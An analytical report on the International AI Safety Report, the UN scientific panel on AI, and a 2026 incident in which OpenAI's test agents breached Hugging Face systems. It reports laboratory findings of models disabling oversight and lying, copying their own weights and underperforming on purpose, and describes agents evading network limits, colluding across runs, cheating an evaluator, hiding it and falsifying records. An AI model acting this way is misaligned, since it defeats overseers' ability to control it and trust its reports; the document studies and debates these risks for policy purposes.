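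The 2025 International AI Safety Report also discusses some mathematical models which suggest that most goals a capable AI system might acquire would give it a reason to escape supervision, because an overseer could interfere with almost any of them. The report cautions that some important models wrongly assume that a system is equally likely to generalise from its training in every possible way. Researchers also cannot directly observe the "goals" of a general-purpose AI model.

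The 2026 International AI Safety Report left out the mathematical argument and described experiments on recent models instead. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been led to believe were its own weights to a new server. Some models also scored lower on ability tests after learning that a high score would restrict their use.

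These results are more relevant to current AI than the example of a coin in a video game, but telling a model to succeed at all costs makes bad behaviour more likely. The experiments show that models can undermine oversight, but are weaker evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction. They also report that the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and could not reliably complete some of the steps needed to copy themselves, such as passing identity checks for renting computing power.

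The 2026 edition adds opportunity as a third condition, alongside ability and tendency. The danger depends on what an AI agent can reach, what it has permission to do and how important the systems it connects to are. An agent that can create new computing resources in the cloud has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks. This addition is helpful because a company or government can change an agent's permissions today, even if nobody knows how to reliably change its tendencies.

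The 2025 International AI Safety Report asked for analysis of which abilities an AI system would need to escape control, and the 2026 edition still listed the lack of detailed threat modelling as a main gap. It also said that nobody knew where to set the threshold for mandatory safeguards, or whether the behaviour seen in laboratories would become a real danger as models improved. The 2025 edition said that evidence from independent evaluators would be especially valuable.

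The February 2026 report described only rudimentary forms of the relevant abilities, found in specific laboratory settings, but this account soon needed revision. On 23 September, Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that companies' AI agents had recently escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and tried to hide their cheating. A Key Update would have been a natural place to examine how far those events changed the assessment.

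### How much evidence should governments demand?

Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence dilemma but do not say how much evidence is enough. Two of the report's writers have addressed that question elsewhere. One of them, Stephen Casper, wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) with David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. They accept that evidence is essential but argue that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they set too high a standard of evidence for regulation.

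Their main reason is that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose about their products. Some harms are easy to measure, while others are spread thinly across society. A harm that has never happened leaves no record. A government could therefore treat every published study fairly and still reach a lopsided view of the dangers. Casper and his co-authors also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more evidence to delay regulation.

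"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" argues that the first aim of AI regulation should be to find out more about the risks. It proposes 15 goals, including registering models, requiring independent risk assessments, collecting incident reports and protecting whistleblowers. It also compares the rules in seven jurisdictions, including China, the European Union and the United States, and finds that all of them could do much more.

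Rishi Bommasani and colleagues are more sympathetic to the phrase "evidence-based policy" but reach a similar practical conclusion. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, they argue that policy should help produce evidence as well as follow it. Governments could encourage testing before release, require companies to reveal more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith.

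The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both support rules that produce information, and a good reason to look for a danger is enough to justify such rules. Laboratory results already provide that reason for loss of control. Requiring proof of actual harm would be unworkable for that risk, because by definition people might be unable to recover from it.

One objection to reporting rules is that they take up staff time, can expose trade secrets and are hardest on small companies. Governments can limit these burdens by applying the rules only to the largest developers. A more serious problem is that collecting evidence can become a way to delay action. A government could receive incident reports for years and always ask for more. To prevent this, it could announce in advance which findings would lead to stricter rules, as the National Academies committee recommended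 for biology.

Neither paper establishes how much evidence would justify a costly restriction, such as a ban on training more powerful models. A measure should require more evidence if it is costly or hard to reverse, and less if waiting could make the harm permanent. These considerations conflict in the case of a ban, so people who accept the same evidence can still disagree about whether to impose one.

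### Dobbe's criticism

A week after the first edition appeared, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argued in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) that the report's writers had misunderstood safety. Dobbe works in system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from the interaction of machines, people and organisations. In his view, nobody can call an AI model safe or unsafe without knowing who uses it, for what purpose and under what rules.

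Dobbe objects to the report's definitions, which he thinks confuse safety with reliability. The 2025 report defines an AI system's safety mainly by whether it avoids harmful outputs, and it counts software such as filters and user interfaces as part of the system, but not the people using it. A reliable system can still be dangerous, since facial recognition that works perfectly can help a government persecute a minority. Flying remains safe even though weather forecasts for aircraft are sometimes wrong, because pilots receive new measurements and train for sudden changes.

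Dobbe also complains that the report lists risks without explaining how they were chosen. He dislikes the phrase "unintended harm", because once developers know that a model makes certain mistakes, they can foresee the harm and should take responsibility for preventing it. He concludes that safe general-purpose AI is an oxymoron and suggests that hospitals, power grids and other critical services may often be better off with simpler systems built for one purpose.

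Dobbe's argument is strong for these settings. A hospital can decide which tasks an AI system performs, train its staff and require a doctor to check the results, and these choices may matter more than another safety filter. His argument is weaker for deliberate misuse, because someone who wants to make a pathogen will not follow a hospital's procedures. The developer's controls may be one of the few barriers before that person reaches a laboratory. Dobbe could reply that this is a reason not to build such general models, and the disagreement would then be about whether society should give up their benefits.

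The 2025 report already discussed competition between companies and the information they keep private, and Dobbe himself credits its writers with recognising the need for system safety. The 2026 edition moves further towards his approach. Its chapter on risk management, previously titled "Technical approaches to risk management", is now called "Risk management" and has sections on institutional challenges and on society's ability to recover from harm. The new attention to an agent's access and permissions also fits his approach. Dobbe informally reviewed the 2026 edition, and one of its core writers, Shalaleh Rismani, had earlier published with him on system safety, but this does not prove that his criticism caused the changes.

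### Too alarming or too cautious?

People who doubt the extreme risks can object that the report's choice of topics exaggerates those risks. The 2026 edition has a full section on loss of control but no longer has sections on bias or privacy, where harm is already well documented. Bengio and colleagues can answer that they state their focus openly, acknowledge AI's benefits and say that current systems lack the abilities needed for loss of control. They also kept sections on fraud, unreliable systems and other present harms.

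People who consider catastrophe likely can make the opposite complaint. The phrase "some experts" could describe half the field or a handful of people, so readers may mistake a common fear for a fringe opinion, or the reverse. The report could reduce both problems by citing surveys and showing the spread of answers. It used the Forecasting Research Institute's work to describe future capabilities but gave no comparable figures for loss of control.

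### Advice without recommendations

Neither edition recommends a policy, which helps explain how governments with very different approaches to AI can contribute alongside companies they might regulate. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the 2026 edition, told China Daily that policymakers of all views should try to understand a "potentially quite wild situation".

In practice, the International AI Safety Report sometimes comes close to giving advice. It states that managing loss of control could require "substantial advance preparation", which a minister could reasonably read as a suggestion to start preparing. It also raises the question of whether there should be rules about what AI systems may access in different settings.

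Bengio is more direct when he speaks as a researcher rather than as chair. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: ‘The ball is in policymakers’ hands’* (2026), he argued that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest. He has also signed open letters calling for a pause and for a ban on superintelligence. Critics may suspect that these opinions influence the report. The large writing team and outside reviewers limit that risk, but Bengio still has final responsibility.

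The lack of recommendations also makes the report less useful. A government can learn from it which safeguards exist and how each one fails, but not which to adopt first. Comparing safeguards is partly a scientific task. The writers could estimate, where the evidence allows, how much risk each one removes and what it costs, and still leave the choice to elected politicians.

### How governments have used it

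Governments have presented the report at summits and shared it with officials and the public, but there is little evidence that it has changed their decisions. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarises the findings in *International AI safety report 2026* and names the country's panel member, Liming Zhu. Researchers at the 2025 meeting in Singapore, which Singapore's government supported, based their list of research priorities partly on the report's first edition.

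The international report has come closest to directly influencing policy in California. In June 2025 a group of experts convened at the governor's request published a report on how the state should govern frontier AI. It adopted the international report's division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Bommasani was a lead writer of the Californian report and helped write the international one, so the ideas may have reached California through him as much as through the published text.

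## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

About 30 governments nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader mandate because it comes from the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote. Governments agreed in September 2024 to create the panel and took another eleven months to settle its terms.

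### A mandate with few working rules

The UN General Assembly set the panel's terms in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually called resolution 79/325. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and do not represent a government or an employer. At most two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not join. The members elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

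The panel synthesises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and does not test models itself. Every year it must produce a summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can describe how well incident reporting works in aviation, for example, but cannot tell governments to require it for AI. It may also publish shorter briefs on particular subjects. The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days, created by the same resolution, where governments, companies and other groups discuss policy.

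The resolution excludes military AI. This boundary is hard to draw for cyberattacks, because an army and a criminal gang can use the same model in the same way. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, told the Assembly in June that the panel had avoided military applications but would discuss criminal and terrorist uses of the same abilities, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

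The panel has no budget of its own. The Secretary-General has to support it from existing resources, and governments, companies and foundations can make voluntary contributions, which must be public.

The resolution also leaves out most of the panel's working rules. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. In the climate panel and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member states decides how to prepare reports and handle conflicts of interest. The AI panel's members have had to work out most of this themselves, which gives governments fewer ways to interfere but means that nobody outside the panel has approved its methods.

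### From 2,600 candidates to 40 members

The UN invited applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the *FAQ* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and about one in 65 won a place. Three UN bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, reviewed the candidates, and Secretary-General António Guterres then sent the Assembly a list of 40 names. The 19 women and 21 men come from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States.

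The Assembly had adopted the resolution by consensus, but on 12 February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

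The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, objected that the panel went far beyond the UN's proper role. She also said her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). This objection is weak against a panel that cannot make or even recommend rules, but it has more force against the Dialogue, where governments might eventually negotiate them.

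Lovelace's complaint that the selection was not transparent deserves more attention. The resolution lists the criteria, including expertise, geography, gender and a country's level of technological development, but not how much each one counts, so a rejected expert could not tell from these criteria whether the reviewers had found a better scientist or needed someone from another region.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Andrei Neznamov, the expert nominated by Russia. Its representative said that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a managing role at a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not reject one person without opposing the other 39.

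Supporters argued for the panel mainly on grounds of fairness. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc and China, wanted those countries to have a say in the future of AI. Spain's representative argued that no state could build the necessary rules alone. The United Kingdom also voted in favour, but asked the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and managing disagreements.

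### A report in less than five months

The members first met on 3 March and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The panel had to present a report in early July and divided the work among seven groups. Every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. After a meeting in Madrid in April, volunteers from each group formed a small team to make urgent editorial decisions. Ressa later said the writing took about a month and a half.

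No government or UN office had to approve the text. It also seems to have had no formal outside review like the climate panel's two rounds of comments, since Bengio described consulting experts beyond the panel as something it might set up later. This was a reasonable way to meet the deadline for a preliminary report, but it meant the 40 members were the main people checking their own work.

The result appeared on 1 July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page lists its seven domains:

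- AI science and the likely direction of progress
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, wider systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The United Nations panel covers several subjects that Bengio's other report had dropped. It points out, for instance, that people speak more than 7,000 languages but AI developers serve only a small fraction of them. It also says more about AI's benefits and the conditions they depend on. In India, for example, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The programme prevented blindness because an existing care network made sure that patients received treatment after a positive result.

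### Measuring AI, and what nobody has measured

The panel's main finding about measurement is that AI is improving faster than people can assess it. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%, which leaves little room for better models to score higher. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, which its designers meant to be much harder, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

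Many of the testing problems the panel lists will be familiar to evaluators, such as models that memorise answers or recognise a test. The panel also says that a model capable of deception could deliberately do badly when it recognises a test of dangerous abilities, either on someone's instructions or by its own choice. Several AI agents working together may also get in each other's way or collude, which a test of one model alone would not reveal.

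The panel regards independent assessment as essential but describes the institutions that could provide it as "embryonic". One response it discusses is monitoring AI after release, through incident reports and anonymised data on how people use it. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already maintain incident databases. But companies have no common standard for analysing usage data while protecting privacy, and nobody can monitor a model that a user has downloaded.

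Tucker, Dignum and three other researchers at Umeå University in Sweden note in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the panel warns about companies assessing themselves but bases many of its own claims about AI progress on evidence from companies or groups close to them. The criticism is partly fair. The panel took its main chart of test scores from Epoch AI, which is not a developer, though OpenAI paid for one of the three tests shown. The panel could have explained how much it trusted each source and why.

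The report ends with a list of gaps in the evidence. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), they include AI's effects on productivity and jobs, the risk of chemical and biological misuse, AI's use of energy and other resources, and whether governance measures work in practice. Researchers also don't know how millions of individual conversations with AI combine to affect society. The inclusion of biological misuse is useful for governments because much of the public debate treats that risk as already understood.

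Some of these gaps, such as AI's effect on employment, are hard to close. Bengio said at the launch that studies of AI and jobs often take a year or two, by which time the models have changed. The panel cites job losses in the United States and almost no effect in Denmark as evidence that institutions matter. That may be right, but the American figure covers only workers aged 22 to 25, so the results could also differ because the researchers studied different people.

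### What "broad consensus" means

The report represents "a broad consensus among its members", but the panel does not expect any member to endorse every point. Bengio told the Assembly that each member could read the whole text at the end and either approve it or disagree, and that any disagreement would have appeared in the report. He said no member could veto the text, and none asked to be listed as a dissenter.

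Experts from the United States, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and 32 other countries put their names to the same account of AI, and none disagreed with it strongly enough to insist on a published dissent.

Readers can't tell from the disclaimer how many members support any particular finding. Suppose a report contains 100 findings and 36 of the 40 members support each one. Every member could then reject ten findings, and the disclaimer would still be accurate. It would also be accurate if all 40 members accepted everything except one minor sentence. The panel hasn't defined how many members must agree for a consensus to be "broad". The disclaimer also describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", where the drafters presumably meant "unanimous".

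The wording of the findings does not fill this gap. The panel warns, for example, that weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Members could accept that sentence whether they put the chance at 1% or 50%. The climate panel's guidance would require its authors to rate the evidence and the level of agreement behind such a claim. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to adopt similar language and to set out competing views where experts disagree. Both changes would help, and the second would fit the panel's description of its mandate, which is to document disagreements as well as consensus.

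Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", and told journalists that it contained the minimum on which all the members agreed. The disclaimer does not describe unanimous agreement, and Bengio said the report included points on which a sufficient majority agreed. Negotiation plausibly removed some alarming claims, but it could have removed some reassuring ones too, so it does not follow that the true risk is higher than the report suggests.

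### How governments received it

At the Assembly's meeting on 19 June, governments had told the panel what they wanted from it. India asked for as much attention to AI's opportunities as to its dangers. Uruguay, again on behalf of the developing countries' bloc and China, asked for concrete recommendations on access to technology and how to pay for it. The European Union asked how the panel handled disagreements and managed conflicts of interest among members with ties to technology companies.

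Bengio replied that the panel would make no recommendations, because doing so would quickly politicise it. At the launch, according to a United Nations transcript, a journalist pointed out that climate scientists had spent decades explaining the science without getting enough action. Bengio answered that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, as he thought had happened to some extent with the climate panel's summaries. Governments could discuss their preferences in the Dialogue, and scientists remained free to campaign as individuals.

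El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. UN News (2026) described it as talks on regulating a technology that was changing faster than the rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) expected more than 30 of its members to attend. Delegations had only five days to study the report before they arrived, and there seem to be few detailed public accounts of how they responded to its findings. A warm reception from most governments would fit what they had said in June, but that is an inference. The Assembly's vote in February is not evidence that governments approved of the report, because it had not yet been written.

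Published reactions from academics were mixed. Fudan University, in Shanghai, called the report a "positive and pragmatic start" and welcomed its attention to poorer countries and to open models from Chinese developers. Tucker and colleagues thought it gave too much weight to frontier AI and catastrophe, and too little to existing laws such as the European Union's AI Act. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* argued that the panel's definition of AI left out the people who build it. Both criticisms come from people who want stronger accountability for AI companies, whereas the American objection is that the UN should not be involved at all.

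### Who sees the members' interests

Resolution 79/325 requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal ones, and members to keep their disclosures up to date. It does not require the UN to publish the disclosures, and it has no rule about when a member must stay out of a discussion.

Ressa told the Assembly in June that the panel had other protections, such as strict limits on who could attend its meetings or see its documents. Members also raise with one another concerns about undue influence. These measures make it harder for outsiders to interfere, but they don't help the public judge whether a member's own interests have affected the text.

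Tucker and colleagues compare the practice of other scientific bodies.

| Body | What happens to members' declarations |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | It publishes individual forms in a searchable database |
| World Health Organization | It discloses members' interests before meetings and reports |
| Climate panel | A standing committee reviews confidential forms |
| UN panel on AI | Members disclose their interests, but the declarations had not been published by July 2026 |

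Confidential forms are not unusual, but the climate panel has a committee that examines them. The UN panel could create a similar committee without waiting for governments to change the resolution.

The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain fund the panel, along with the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation set up by the founder of eBay. The report names these donors but not how much each gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. They recommend pooling the contributions so that no donor can link its money to a particular piece of work.

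The British newspaper Byline Times made a more serious allegation on 25 September 2026, reporting that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*). The UN's published documents confirm the disclosure rule and the panel's own donors, but not the alleged ties. No other outlet seems to have verified those ties, so they should count as one newspaper's findings for now.

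Even if the ties are real, their importance depends on the details. A disclosure rule exists because experts are likely to have conflicts, so disclosing one is not an admission of bias. A shared donor can also be a weak connection. Tech Policy Press discloses grants from the Omidyar Network, yet it published Tucker and colleagues' criticism of a panel with the same donor. A grant that pays a member's salary would be a much stronger reason for concern.

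Some members have more direct ties to the industry, and these are public. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) identifies Joëlle Barral as a senior director at Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse as a principal research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory. Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud computing business. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page. His interest is opposite to that of the members with industry ties, because warnings about dangerous AI may make his group's research seem more valuable.

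Excluding all these people would deprive the panel of knowledge it needs. A more proportionate rule would bar members from drafting passages about their employer's models or their organisation's research. It would also require the panel to publish a short statement of each member's interests with the report, so that readers could judge how much a connection matters.

Independence from governments depends on different safeguards. The panel's secretariat gives logistical and other support but does not direct the science. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other UN bodies. Oweke recalls that governments were unwilling to give the role to this office alone, and Tucker and colleagues object that it has its own policy agenda. There is no evidence that the office altered the report, but the people who organise meetings and prepare documents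 can influence what busy experts pay attention to.

### Do two reports make two opinions?

Bengio, Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Balaraman Ravindran of India are all panel members who also worked on the *International AI Safety Report*. The two groups agree that tests are falling behind AI and that nobody can yet guarantee control of highly autonomous systems. A minister might reasonably think this agreement makes the findings twice as secure.

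A second panel's endorsement may add no new evidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose an expert panel endorses a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false. A reader who starts at 50% confidence should rise to 73% after one endorsement. A second endorsement from a fully independent panel would raise that to 88%. If the second panel copied the first, the reader should stay at 73%.

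The UN panel falls somewhere between these cases. It shares only four of its 40 members with the *International AI Safety Report*, and the other 36 could have objected. However, one of the four leads both projects, and Ressa told the Assembly that the panel had relied on the report for its synthesis of AI's impacts and risks, calling it an important source. On those subjects, the UN report is closer to an endorsement by a larger and more international group than to a second investigation.

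That endorsement still has political value, because a government that distrusts a report commissioned in London may accept the same conclusion from a panel that includes its own scientists. Its scientific value is smaller, and would be limited even if the groups shared no members, because both rely on many of the same studies. Two panels can both be wrong if they cite the same badly designed laboratory experiment on shutdown. Having a new team repeat the experiment would add more than having a third panel review it.

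The UN report offers more independent evidence on subjects where the panel's other members have their own expertise, such as health, human rights and languages. The panel could make its passages on frontier risks more independent too by asking members who did not work on Bengio's other report to draft them from the original studies. If those members reached the same conclusions as that report, their agreement would be stronger evidence that the conclusions are correct.

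### The 2027 review

The panel plans to publish its first full annual report in 2027, in time for the second Dialogue in New York that May. It can respond to events sooner through its briefs. The panel announced the first brief on 21 September 2026 in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief is about a breach of Hugging Face's systems by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue will consult governments and try to agree on priorities for governing AI internationally.

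Those priorities will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments promised to create the panel. The Assembly will hold the review during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Under resolution 79/325, it "may" then decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The resolution does not specify what happens if the Assembly makes no decision. The current members' terms run until February 2029, so governments could end the panel before those terms are over.

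By then Guterres, the panel's most prominent supporter at the UN, will have left office after ten years as Secretary-General. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes his departure as a critical moment for AI governance. His successor will be in office for the review and will recommend the panel's next members if the present rules continue.

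The vote of 117 to two suggests that the panel could survive American opposition in the Assembly, where a majority can renew its mandate. Money may be a bigger problem, because a majority cannot make anyone fund the panel. Bengio asked governments in June to keep paying for in-person meetings, and Guterres opened the launch of the report by complaining that member states do not always pay their UN contributions in full or on time.

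## The UN panel's brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests compromised parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No human directed the individual steps. Researchers broadly agree on these facts but disagree about whether they show a dangerous tendency in AI agents or an ordinary failure by the company that ran them.

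The known damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets. OpenAI later traced the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that it had not intended to release.

### What the panel reported and what it inferred

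The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It published the brief on 21 September 2026 as an "advance unedited version", and promised to post revisions in the same place and list the earlier versions. The panel relied on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR and earlier research, and did not conduct its own investigation.

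The panel reports as fact that agents got around restrictions on their network access, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

The panel infers from these facts and the earlier research that training can produce misaligned goals, meaning goals that conflict with what people intended. This can happen through reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the task properly, or reward tampering, in which it interferes with the scoring itself. The panel also concludes that greater ability can help a misaligned system find loopholes and hide its actions.

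The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), is more dramatic. It warns that current training can lead agents to "adopt goals of their own" and that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". In it, Bengio says that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". This is only partly right, because the agents damaged real systems but did so while OpenAI was testing them. The incident therefore doesn't show how often agents behave this way in ordinary use.

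The panel declines to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It doesn't treat that uncertainty as reassuring, because stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones. Both positions are sensible, given how widely expert estimates differ.

### The only outside investigation

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. As usual, METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

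METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that a mistake in the test had made impossible. They worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway. Their written reasoning refers to a check that would disqualify improper solutions, although as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put one in place. METR thinks the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the scoring worked.

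METR describes weaknesses in the evidence. The team had so much material that it left much of the reading to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable". Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records METR evaluated. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says that, except where noted, these restrictions left out nothing important to its conclusions. METR also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It admits that this worry affected some drafting decisions, but stands by its findings.

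More importantly, OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, and METR concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. METR did not examine earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's internal investigation and planned remedies. The UN panel therefore had independent evidence of what the agents did during that week, but depended mostly on OpenAI for the rest. This may help explain why the brief concentrates on the agents, since nobody outside the company had published a comparable investigation of its managers' decisions.

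### The reply from Umeå

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) responded on 6 October in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. All three had also criticised the panel's July report.

They begin by asking why the panel chose this incident and why it presented the problem as one of AI agents. In their view, this framing made a familiar failure of secure design and oversight look like a new technical puzzle, and drew attention away from the company's incentives. The panel had a good reason to choose this incident, because few AI incidents come with disclosures from both companies and an outside investigation. But the best-documented incident may not be typical, and this one did less harm than many others the panel could have studied, such as large-scale fraud.

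Their second objection is that the brief describes a company's failure as a model's. They argue that the system did "exactly what it was built to do". OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts became the logical route. The argument is persuasive about who was responsible, but "exactly" goes too far. OpenAI ran the test to measure how well agents could attack assigned targets, which did not include Hugging Face.

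Third, Tucker and colleagues think the brief favours technical remedies over legal liability. The brief discusses liability but raises difficulties about proving causation, defining reasonable care and covering losses too large for one firm. Its critics answer that corporate misbehaviour is already enough reason to act, without relying on disputed claims about catastrophe.

They have the better argument about the Hugging Face breach, where the company, the victim and the approximate damage are all known. Liability is a weaker remedy for a disaster. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could cause $5 trillion in damage. It could pay at most a tenth of that, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to be careful. Liability also gives a company a motive to make its agents safe, but no method for doing so.

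There may also be a legal gap before any damage occurs, and a better-trained model would not close it. Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the incident-reporting rules of the European Union's AI Act, which exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

The fourth complaint is that the panel itself is opaque, as Tucker and colleagues had already argued in July. The announcement of the brief doesn't say which members drafted it or why they picked the subject. Naming the drafters would be easy and useful, especially as Bengio also leads an organisation that works on the problem the brief describes.

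### Did the agents "cheat" and "sacrifice" themselves?

The critics also object to describing model behaviour in human terms. They argue that an agent's written reasoning reflects only which words are plausible given its training data and the preceding text, so researchers should not read it as the notes of a humanlike mind or infer intentions from it.

The brief anticipates this objection by stating that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and "do not imply humanlike minds or subjective experience". It also says the behaviour follows from companies' deliberate choices about training, testing and deployment, which concedes much of the critics' case about responsibility. But Tucker and colleagues point out that the brief then says agents "willingly" risked their reward in a "sacrifice" for the group.

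METR's evidence suggests a less heroic description. Agents did run experiments that could have lost them a passing score, but some already expected to be disqualified and had little to lose. The panel could have written that the agents "ran tests that risked their own score to provide information for other agents". The word "cheat" is easier to defend, because a reader can check whether an agent got its score in a forbidden way without knowing anything about its mind.

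Other writers are just as divided. Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, complains that the AI industry finds intention in everything models do. Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, defends describing agents in human terms because those terms predict behaviour better. He argues that people who expect agents to act like humans need no new theory to explain why some organised others, took risks for the group or refused to cooperate. He compares using these terms to saying that Amazon "wants" something, which does not imply that a company has feelings. But behaviour is easy to explain after it has happened, and his claim would be stronger if people who think this way made specific predictions before the next incident.

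The philosopher Nicholas Shea takes a position between them in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026). He argues that AI agents, unlike rocks, have purposes, but that these currently come from outside, whereas living things have purposes of their own. On this view, the press release was wrong to warn of "goals of their own", since the agents were pursuing a test score that OpenAI had told them to pursue. But an agent that pursues somebody else's goal by forbidden means can do just as much damage.

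### Both readings can be true

Poor security explains how the agents could reach systems outside the test, and poor supervision helps explain how the activity could continue for days. Neither explains why agents joined the attack after recognising it was outside their task, or why they tried to hide their cheating. Misalignment explains these facts better, but not why OpenAI set impossible tasks or failed to contain the agents.

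The two explanations can both be true. Bengio's three conditions include an environment that allowed the attack, and OpenAI was responsible for that environment. The press release calls neglected cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson". Even with OpenAI responsible for the environment, it is still worth finding out why the model attacked.

Tucker and colleagues disagree with the panel mainly about future incidents. They expect competent security and legal pressure to prevent most repeats, whereas the panel expects the same security to fail more often as agents become better at planning around it. The 2026 incident cannot settle this because the attack succeeded against neglected defences, which provides little evidence of how well good ones would have held up.

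Both sides also see support in similar incidents elsewhere. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of cases across all the major AI companies in which agents clearly violated people's intentions. Bengio sees such a pattern as a reason to question how companies train agents, while the critics see it as a sign that the industry tests its products carelessly. The companies share training methods and commercial pressures, so the pattern fits either explanation.

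### What would separate the explanations?

OpenAI may already hold some of the most useful evidence, because it ran several models through the same tests, including the publicly known GPT-5.6 Sol and an unusually persistent internal model. If agents based on one model joined the attack far more often than agents based on other models with the same tasks and opportunities, the difference would have to come from the models. That would support the panel's concern about training, but it would not excuse OpenAI, which chose the training.

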